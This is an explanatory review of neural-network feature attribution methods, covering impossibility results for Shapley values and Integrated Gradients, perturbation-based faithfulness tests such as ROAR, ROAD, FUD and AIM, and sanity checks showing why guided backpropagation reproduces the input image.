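Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already found a similar conflict. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear in each one, with f(x) = w·x + b. It seems reasonable that the attribution should be the same throughout a region, since the network applies the same linear function to every input there. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence on the input. The gradient satisfies it because the gradient equals w everywhere in the region.

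They also want completeness, which they define more broadly than usual as being able to recover the output from the attribution and the input. They prove that no attribution method can have both properties for all piecewise linear functions. With d inputs, a linear region has d weights and a constant b, and d scores cannot hold d + 1 independent numbers.

Their example for IG uses a function that jumps when only one of its inputs exceeds 1. The following continuous function gives the same scores at the points they consider:

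f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1).

When both inputs are above 1, the slope is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), the IG scores are as follows.

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking reverses even though all three points are in the same linear region, because the scores include the part of the path below 1, where x₂ has the steeper slope. The Shapley value gives the same scores because f has no joint effects.

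*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that a local version of the sensitivity axiom also contradicts completeness. The local version requires a score of zero for any input that has no effect near the point being explained. For min(x, 1) at x = 3, with a baseline of 0, the score must therefore be 0, but completeness requires it to be 1.

Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict by giving credit to the network's constants, called biases, as well as to its inputs. For a ReLU network,

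f(x) = Σ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases. This is exact, and the gradients in it are constant within each linear region. For the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all the credit goes to the outer constant 1 and none to x. This is a correct account of the network's arithmetic, but it gives up the aim of dividing the output among the inputs. Their heat-map version, FullGrad, goes back to one number per pixel. It takes absolute values and rescales the maps before adding them, so the result no longer satisfies completeness.

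Having too few numbers is a problem even for very simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for functions with a single group of correlated inputs. For example, adding up scores can't reproduce the outputs of the lamp with two switches. Each switch would need a score of 0, because neither lights the lamp alone, but the two scores would have to sum to 1, because both switches together light it.

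### Irrelevant inputs with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang judge attributions by logic instead of slopes. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines an input as relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. The paper calls Shapley scores misleading if the scores conflict with relevance.

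A regression tree from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, is a small example. It has two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

- If x₁ = 1, the output is 1.
- If x₁ = 0, the output is −½ when x₂ = 0 and 1½ when x₂ = 1.

At the input (1, 1), the value of x₁ alone determines the output, so x₂ is irrelevant. Yet if v(S) is the average output over all combinations of the absent inputs, the Shapley scores are 0 for x₁ and ¼ for x₂. The score for x₁ is 0 because adding it first raises the average output from ¾ to 1, adding it after x₂ lowers the average from 1¼ to 1, and the two changes cancel. Létoffé and colleagues report similar cases for continuous and differentiable models.

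Huang and Marques-Silva prove that for any number of inputs from four upwards, some functions give an irrelevant input the highest score. Their four-input example outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the first three inputs guarantee this on their own, so x₄ is irrelevant. But x₄ scores 0.17, while each of the others scores −0.12. With a fixed baseline of all zeros, x₄ still scores highest, at ¼, compared with −1/12 for each of the others.

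It is less clear how common such cases are. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible functions of five inputs give some relevant input a score of zero. They describe their bounds as loose, so the true number may be far higher. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) adds cases from classifiers trained on public datasets.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that relevance and contribution are different. In the regression tree, the output of 1 is ¼ above average, and learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output if x₁ is unknown. The null-input axiom doesn't apply to x₂, because x₂ changes the output when x₁ = 0. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that people use the scores to decide which inputs to examine, and that an irrelevant input is never needed to keep the prediction or to change it. This is a good objection to using the scores to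 judge what would change a decision, but it doesn't show that they divide the difference from the average incorrectly.

### Repairing the value function

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces the problem to sets of inputs that should not count towards importance. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead keeps the Shapley formula and proposes several new value functions. The value function Létoffé and colleagues now favour sets v(S) = 1 if the inputs in S are sufficient for the prediction and v(S) = 0 otherwise. An input then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For a numerical output, the user must also decide how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction.

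The table compares the Shapley scores for the regression tree at (1, 1) under four value functions.

| Value function | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all combinations | 0 | ¼ |
| Baseline (0, 0) | ½ | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 1) | −½ | 0 |
| 1 if S is sufficient, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The baseline (0, 1) also gives x₂ a score of zero, because it differs from the input only in x₁. It gives x₁ a score of −½, which shows that the output is lower than it would have been with x₁ = 0. The repaired scores can't show how much an input moved the output, or in which direction, because they are never negative and sum to 1 whatever the output is.

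Sufficiency is also hard to verify for a large network, because it must hold for every possible value of the remaining inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) notes that the method needs only a way to decide whether a set is sufficient. In practice, the researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks complex models on a sample of inputs, so its guarantee covers only that sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked inputs under SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on MNIST. The experiment confirms that the two value functions can give very different rankings. It is evidence that nuSHAP's rankings are better only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

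### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about a different problem, which arises when inputs are strongly correlated. A lender's model might use income or the ratio of debt to income, and training it again with a different random seed can change which of them ranks higher. The theorem concerns rankings of inputs by their overall importance to a model, and three properties that we might want such a ranking to have:

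- **Faithful:** whenever a model's own importance scores put one input above another, so does the ranking.
- **Stable:** the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Faithful" and "complete" have unusual meanings here. A faithful ranking is faithful to the scores, which may themselves misrepresent the network. "Complete" does not mean that the scores sum to the output.

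If two possible models score a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their paper wrongly says that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although the Shapley value and IG satisfy both.

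The impossibility is simple, so its practical importance depends on how often models disagree. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They also derive formulas for how unequal the scores of two equally useful inputs should become in gradient-boosted trees, where each decision tree corrects the errors of the previous ones. For a correlation of 0.9, the simplest formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They used the proof assistant Lean to verify that this formula follows from their assumptions about training, but the proof doesn't show that those assumptions hold.

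Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their importance scores and reporting ties between interchangeable inputs. This suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs matter for a task. A lender that has to explain one deployed model's decision doesn't need a ranking that also holds for models it never used. If two models rely on different inputs, their explanations should differ.

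## How is faithfulness measured when the true contributions are unknown?

Since attributions have no accepted ground truth, researchers usually judge them with perturbation tests, which remove or change some of the inputs and compare the network's response with the one expected from the attribution scores. These tests differ in which inputs they remove, what they replace them with, and which response counts as a success. Each choice can change which explanation ranks highest.

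### Curves, drops and squared errors

The deletion test checks only the order of the scores. Let N be the set of all inputs and Tₖ the k inputs with the highest scores. The test has three steps:

1. Record the output for the complete input.
2. Remove the highest-scoring input (or the top few percent of pixels) and record the output again.
3. Continue down the ranking and average the outputs v(N∖Tₖ), which gives the area under the deletion curve.

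A low deletion area is good, because removing the most important inputs first should make the output fall quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input, restores the inputs in the same order and averages v(Tₖ). Here a high area is good. Many papers report the insertion area minus the deletion area. *READ* (2026), which explains video classifiers, computes this difference using 14 steps, from 1/16 to 14/16 of the video.

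In the study room, a ranking that puts the book first gives outputs of 5, 0, 0, 0 under deletion and 0, 3, 3, 5 under insertion. A ranking that puts the book last gives 5, 3, 3, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 5, so the first ranking does better on both tests. But occlusion scores of 5, 2 and 2 get the same result as Shapley scores of 3⅔, ⅔ and ⅔, because the order is the same. The curves can't show whether a method has divided a joint effect well unless the division changes the ranking.

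Two other tests apply to explanations that name a set of inputs R, such as the top five words of a review:

comprehensiveness(R) = v(N) − v(N∖R)

sufficiency(R) = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's output falls when the inputs that the explanation identifies as important are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is how much the output falls when only those inputs are kept, and it should be low. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for text classifiers. They also averaged each measure across cutoffs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

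Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For a random change I to the input, it compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change:

infidelity(a) = E[(Σ aᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²].

A lower score is better. If each input is either on or off, Iᵢ is 1 for the inputs that the test removes and 0 for the others.

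### One switch out of two

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results for an explanation that names a single input. The AND function is the lamp with two switches in series, and the OR function is a lamp that lights when either switch is on. In each case, both switches are on and the explanation names only the first.

| Function | Output with both | Without input 1 | With only input 1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
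|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (best possible) | 1 (worst possible) |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (worst possible) | 0 (best possible) |

For AND, the explanation passes the comprehensiveness test because the first switch is necessary, but fails the sufficiency test because that switch is not enough on its own. It passes sufficiency and fails comprehensiveness for OR, where the first switch is enough but not necessary.

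Harsanyi dividends show where the conflict comes from. Removing R destroys every effect that involves any member of R, while keeping only R destroys every effect that involves anything outside R. An effect that involves inputs on both sides therefore counts in both tests:

comprehensiveness(R) + sufficiency(R) = v(N) − v(∅) + Σ H(S), summed over all sets S that lie partly inside and partly outside R.

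If the network has no joint effects, the two measures always add up to the same total, so any change that improves one improves the other equally. They can rank two explanations in opposite orders only if the network has joint effects and the explanations separate the inputs that produce them.

### A proof that the criteria conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each contradict the other two. Their example is a function of four on-off inputs. Its output is 20 when all four are on, and switching an input on never lowers it. Switching off just one of the four lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They compare three attributions, and for comprehensiveness and sufficiency they take the two highest-scoring inputs as the explanation.

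| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The first exactly matches every single-input drop, but its top two inputs alone produce an output of only 1. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often such reversals happen in trained networks, but it rules out treating the three tests as noisy measurements of one quantity.

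Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model. A test has to fill this gap with three choices:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs on which the test runs the network.
- **Assessment:** what it computes from the original output and the altered one.
- **Aggregation:** how it combines the results into one number.

They express eight existing tests in these terms.

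| Test | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any chosen set of changes | Squared error of the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size, removed | Actual change, paired with the sum of the scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named inputs removed | Fall in output | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top inputs replaced, in growing sets | Fall in output | Mean |
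| PGI | Noise added to the top inputs | Size of the change | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the named inputs kept | Fall in output, low is good | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top inputs restored, in growing sets | Output | Mean |
| PGU | Noise added to all but the top inputs | Size of the change, low is good | Mean |

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, and PGI and PGU stand for prediction gap on important and unimportant features. AOPC and comprehensiveness assess the same thing and differ only in their comparisons. On this view, the best set of choices depends on how the explanation will be used.

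### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to credit denials. US law requires creditors to state the "principal reasons" for refusing an application. In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the Shapley value to choose these reasons. Their procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history. It then calculates how much the applicant's log-odds of default differ from those of an approved reference profile, and divides that difference among the factors. The denial notice names the factors with the largest shares.

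Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as one faithfulness test would. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values, using KernelSHAP's weights, and correlates the resulting fall in the log-odds with the fraction of the notice's factors in each group.

They find good reasons for one choice in this test, the reference profile. A notice should explain why the application fell short, and one of the official example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The reference should therefore be close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its worked example uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

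How to divide credit for joint effects is harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

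The formulas above give different winners for this applicant too.

| Two-reason notice | Sum of Shapley scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **5.5** | 5.5 | **4** |
| Short history, late payments | 5 | **7** | 6.5 |
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work. If two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, so the framework settled only one of the two choices they examined, though it does show a lender which choice still needs a justification.

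### Inputs that the network has never seen

All these tests share the problem that removing inputs creates data unlike anything in the training set. An image with half its pixels blacked out may confuse a network whichever half is missing, so a fall in the output could reflect the strangeness of the image instead of the importance of the missing pixels. The replacement can also carry information. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Blacking out part of a black cat may make the network more confident.

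A simple check is to compare an explanation with a random ranking. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations of text, compares the effect of removing the highlighted words with the effect of removing the same number of random words in the same way. This largely cancels out the damage that any removal would cause. It may work less well for images, where following a heat map often removes one solid region, while following a random ranking removes scattered dots.

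Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, removed up to half of each image by setting pixels to zero and measured how much accuracy the network lost, on a scale where 1 is the loss from removing the whole image. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest gave 0.762 and removing random pixels gave 0.763, so Grad-CAM was no better than chance when judged by deletion alone.

They then removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured the gap between the two curves. Grad-CAM had the largest gap of any method, at 0.555, while the random ranking's was −0.001. Integrated Gradients (IG) scored 0.843 on deletion, better than Grad-CAM, but had a smaller gap of 0.394. Scattered black dots probably disrupt an image more than one solid patch does, so deletion would favor any method that produces scattered scores.

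If a model processes its input as a sequence, parts of the input can be left out instead of replaced. *READ* tests its video explanations both ways, by filling removed regions with the average of the clip and by omitting them from the sequence. Omission needs no replacement value, but a sequence with gaps may also be unfamiliar to the model.

### Retraining the network

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to make the altered images familiar. The procedure has four steps:

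1. Compute attributions for every image in the training, validation and test sets.
2. Remove the highest-scoring pixels from each image.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the attributions had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Instead, many popular methods did no better than random rankings.

ROAR is flawed because step 4 tests a different network. The earlier model f = x₁ ignores a second input, x₂, that always equals x₁, so a faithful attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model learns to use x₂ and stays perfectly accurate, so ROAR rates the correct attribution as worthless. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can be very different from what the original network used.

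Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify a second information leak in ROAR. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores remain, and these are often informative. A feature that raises the logit of the correct class can still get a negative score for that class's probability if it raises other logits more. In their photograph of a kite, the pixels with negative scores still show part of the kite after ROAR has removed 90% of the image.

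Cai and colleagues' alternative keeps the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, so a good attribution should lead to high accuracy. This doesn't fully solve the problem that retraining creates a new network. In the example with f = x₁, an attribution that wrongly credited x₂ would also do well, because a retrained model could use x₂. They therefore also propose KAFT-C, which retrains only the last layer of the original network and freezes the rest. Frozen layers that ignore x₂ can't start using it. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, KAFT-C is also about 100 times faster than full retraining.

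One metric is the area between two accuracy curves, one from KAFT-C and the other from a version that removes pixels in order of the absolute size of their scores. A larger area is better.

| Network and data | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Smoothed IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | |
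| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

Cai and colleagues treat the first three rows as support for their test, because they had theoretical reasons to expect IG to do best. But they removed pixels by setting them to IG's baseline, which gives IG an advantage over methods with no baseline.

IG barely beat chance on the Swin transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path, as in f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), where IG gives both inputs 0. They recommend averaging over several paths. The example doesn't support this remedy, because the output at (1, 1) equals the output at the baseline. Every complete method that treats the two inputs alike must therefore give both 0, whatever paths it uses.

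### Filling the gap with something realistic

Other researchers keep the network unchanged and try to make the altered images look normal. ROAD, from 2022, replaces a removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. In the version used by Hsieh and colleagues, the four direct neighbours have weights of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together. The noise makes it harder for the network to get information from the shape of the removed area.

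ROAD made the results much more consistent on ImageNet. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the attribution methods twice, once by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and once by removing the lowest first, and correlated the two rankings. Across three networks, the correlations were between −0.62 and −0.31 when they set removed pixels to zero, so methods that ranked well in one test tended to rank poorly in the other. With ROAD's interpolation, the correlations were between 0.76 and 0.82. However, interpolation can preserve much of the original information, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

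FUD, a test that Zhu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image in many small steps. The test keeps the top-ranked pixels, fills the rest with noise, and uses the diffusion model to complete the image, restoring the kept pixels after every step. In the last 5% of the steps, it also uses the classifier's gradient to push the new pixels away from the predicted class, so that the diffusion model doesn't recreate the object. An attribution scores higher if the classifier remains more confident in its prediction.

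Zhu and colleagues tested eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They then measured how easily an automatic detector of unusual inputs could distinguish the altered images from real photographs. A score of 0.5 means the detector couldn't distinguish them.

| Way of altering the image | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | 0.90 | 0.88 |
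| Infidelity | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ROAD | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| FUD | 0.69 | 0.65 |

FUD's images are the most realistic on both networks, but on ResNet-50 they are only slightly more realistic than ROAD's. ROAD is also much faster. FUD takes about four seconds per image with the 100 generation steps the researchers used.

The test needs realistic images, but the information in the replaced pixels also has to be gone. Zhu and colleagues report that FUD's images score far higher than those of other tests on standard measures of image quality. But these measures compare an image with the original, so a perfect score would mean that nothing had been removed. Zhu and colleagues also report that images with half their pixels replaced are almost indistinguishable from the originals. The push away from the predicted class is meant to remove the remaining evidence, but a fall in confidence may then come from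 the push rather than the missing pixels.

They also count smoother curves in FUD's favour. For IG on ResNet-50, a measure of how steadily confidence falls as pixels are removed rises from 0.22 under ordinary deletion to 0.69 under FUD. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an accurate curve doesn't have to fall steadily. Confidence should rise when the test removes pixels that count against the class.

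### Replacing inputs with adversarial values

In adversarial information masking (AIM), Hsieh and colleagues replace the top-ranked input values with those from an adversarial copy, a slightly altered version of the input designed to make the network fail. The method needs no blank value, interpolation rule or generator. To make the copy, they add a little random noise to the original, then take ten steps in the direction that increases the network's error, without letting any value move beyond a set limit. They choose the limit so that accuracy on the full adversarial copy is at about chance level.

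AIM was compared with zeroing and interpolation on nine datasets of images, sounds and brain recordings (EEG). A random ranking should produce no gap between removing the highest-ranked inputs first and removing the lowest-ranked first. For time windows in EEG, the random ranking's gap was 0.126 with zeroing, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with AIM. On images, zeroing did as well as AIM on this check.

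AIM also gave the most consistent rankings of attribution methods in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeroing. Most of its lead came from sound and EEG data. On ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent for all three networks. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that a test can give consistent rankings that are wrong.

The choice of replacement changed the winner. AIM picked a different best method from both other tests in all six types of data.

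| Data | AIM | Interpolation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Sound waves | Gradient, absolute | IG, absolute | IG, absolute |
| Sound spectrograms | SmoothGrad, absolute | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
| EEG channels | SmoothGrad, squared | IG | IG |
| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad, squared | Gradient×Input, absolute | IG |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

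For spectrograms, the plain gradient had a gap of 0.657 under interpolation, the largest of any method. Under AIM, its gap was 0.003, about the same as for a random ranking.

### When the test decides the winner

Mathematics partly explains these reversals. A perturbation test compares an attribution with the network's response to particular changes, so a method that computes something close to those responses has an advantage. For example, Shanklin and colleagues point out that if infidelity is measured by removing one input at a time, only the occlusion scores have an infidelity of zero.

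Suppose that we test the lamp with two switches in series by removing both switches with probability q, and otherwise removing one of them at random. If both switches get the same score a, the infidelity is lowest when

a = (1 + q)/(1 + 3q).

| Removals in the test | Best score for each switch |
|---|---|
| Always one switch (q = 0) | 1, as in occlusion |
| All three removals equally often (q = ⅓) | ⅔ |
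| Always both switches (q = 1) | ½, as in the Shapley value |

The network is the same in every row, so a finding that the Shapley value has lower infidelity than occlusion, or the reverse, may mainly reflect the choice of removals.

The best score also depends on how much the test changes the input. For min(x, 1) at x = 3, small random noise has no effect on the output, so the best score is 0, which is the gradient. If the test sets x to 0, the output falls by 1 over a distance of 3. The best score is then ⅓ per unit, or 1 for the whole change, which is the IG score.

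AIM has a similar built-in bias. Its adversarial copy moves each value in the direction that increases the error. If the movement is small, swapping in one value increases the error roughly in proportion to the absolute value of the gradient there. A ranking by absolute gradient should therefore do well, and a gradient method that takes absolute or squared values did score best on AIM for four of the five types of sound and EEG data. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that absolute size often captures what the model responds to in these signals, but the test's design could produce the same result.

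Some methods use the masking test itself to search for important regions, by masking them and measuring the change in the output. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods get the best insertion and deletion results. The paper's own method, TRACE, samples many masks with a fixed number of regions, keeps the best and samples again near those. It set new records on three image classifiers when used as the starting point for a full ranking. These methods are very good at finding the regions that change the output most when masked, but their success on a masking test can't show that the network's behaviour on masked images explains its behaviour on ordinary ones.

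Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, found another case in a rival method called DiffIG. DiffIG chooses its path using a model trained to predict the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is also the measure reported in its evaluation. This guidance seems to have made little difference, since DiffIG kept 96–99% of its best score without it.

### How often do the metrics agree?

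Zhu and colleagues scored the same eleven attribution methods with five metrics, so their results can be compared directly. The table gives the ranks of five of the methods on four of the metrics, where 1 is best.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Infidelity | FUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Search Attribution | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Boundary-based IG | 5 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
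| IG | 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Across the eleven methods, the rank correlation between insertion and deletion is −0.05, so a method's rank on one barely helps predict its rank on the other. FUD's correlation is −0.02 with insertion and 0.23 with deletion. Insertion and infidelity give similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.95. These correlations are rough because there are only eleven methods and some scores are nearly tied. For example, the six lowest infidelity scores differ by less than 0.001.

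Kavak and Wachinger ran a larger comparison, with 15 methods, nine metrics, three image datasets and two networks. Here insertion and deletion mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.78 between their average scores for the 13 methods tested on both networks. This may be partly because both tests replaced missing pixels with the average colour of the training images. But deletion had a correlation of only 0.08 with another faithfulness metric, monotonicity correlation, which checks whether groups of pixels with larger scores also cause larger changes in the output. Agreement between two metrics therefore depends on the methods and on how pixels are removed, and a high correlation in one benchmark may not carry over to the next.

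Their benchmark also included methods whose maps barely depend on the class being explained. Deconvolution, an older propagation rule, produced almost the same map for the correct class as for a random other class, with a similarity of 0.9999 out of 1. It still had an average deletion area of 0.158, better than the 0.264 of IG with a black baseline, although the two averages don't cover the same networks. Its highest-scoring pixel was on the object in 78% of images. But its faithfulness correlation, which compares sums of scores with changes in the output, was about zero. A paper that reported only deletion and location could therefore present deconvolution as a good explanation of the network.

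Benchmarks are more informative when they change one thing at a time. Several recent methods, including the optimal-transport approach of Zhang, Lin and colleagues, use a generative model to choose a baseline matched to the image and a path from that baseline to the image. Kavak and Wachinger tested the two choices separately. When they shuffled the matched baselines between images, the deletion results improved in all 12 comparisons, so the benefit did not come from the matching. Straightening the paths improved most results for a diffusion model but had mixed results for a second generator.

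The best method overall, which needed no generator, averaged IG over 16 baselines of random noise and came first on seven of the nine metrics. The noise averages out to mid-grey, close to the colour the faithfulness tests used for missing pixels, so part of the method's lead over a black baseline may come from this match. The match can't explain the whole result, because the method also did best on two of the three location measures and on sensitivity to the class, none of which involves removing pixels.

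## How do the methods do when the right answer is known?

Perturbation tests rank attribution methods without using the correct scores. Sometimes, though, researchers know part of the right answer in advance. If they destroy what a network has learned, an explanation of its output should change. If they build a network or an input so that one part of the input can't affect the output, that part should score zero.

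### Scrambling the weights

Many heat maps look like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the sharp boundaries in a photograph without using a network. Such a map would look equally reasonable whether the classifier worked or not. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods for this fault in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and after each step compared the new heat map with the original for the same image. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

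They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST:

- **The plain gradient and Grad-CAM** passed, because their maps changed substantially.
- **Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM** failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, and both methods' maps stayed almost the same.
- **Integrated Gradients (IG) and Gradient×Input** had mixed results. The ranking of their signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird was still visible several steps later.

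The mixed result follows from the formulas. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from its baseline, and randomizing the weights changes the slopes but not the distances. With a black baseline, the black background of an MNIST digit scores zero for every network, so the digit always stands out. IG still depends on the weights, but the picture alone could mislead someone.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were random. The method still fails after the fix, because its maps don't change when only the last layer is random, even though that layer determines which class the network predicts.

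### Why guided backpropagation shows the picture

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters, the result is approximately a copy of the input image, whichever class is being explained.

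A filter with weights w is active on a small patch y of the image only if w·y is positive. An active filter adds V·w to the gradient, where V is the weight connecting it to the output.

1. Random filters point in all directions, but the active ones point towards y on average, so their average is a positive multiple of y.
2. In the plain gradient, V is negative as often as positive. The contributions cancel on average and leave only noise.
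3. Guided backpropagation sets the negative values of V to zero. The rest have a positive average, so the sum over the filters is a positive multiple of y.

Reassembling the patches reproduces the picture. Deconvolution doesn't account for whether a filter was active, so it produces noise in this simple network. Adding max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each neighbourhood, mostly restores the dependence on active filters, and the picture reappears.

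In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the filters drop patches without edges or other patterns they have learned to detect. But the class still has little influence on the map. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained classifier VGG-16 called it a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

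The 2025 survey by Deng and colleagues describes this work as a proof that the two methods only recover the input. That claim is stronger than the theorem, which covers only networks with random weights. For trained networks, the argument rests on an approximation and on experiments.

### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that most other modified backward rules fail too, including Deep Taylor and the common versions of LRP-αβ. A small example shows why Deep Taylor's non-negative fractions are a problem. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its credit to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one.

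| Layers passed | Credit starts at neuron 1 | Credit starts at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the result hardly depends on where the credit started. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices behave this way under mild conditions. Negative fractions can prevent this. If each neuron passes 150% to one neuron below and −50% to the other, the two starting points lead to (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5) after two layers. But LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 uses negative fractions and still converged in the experiments.

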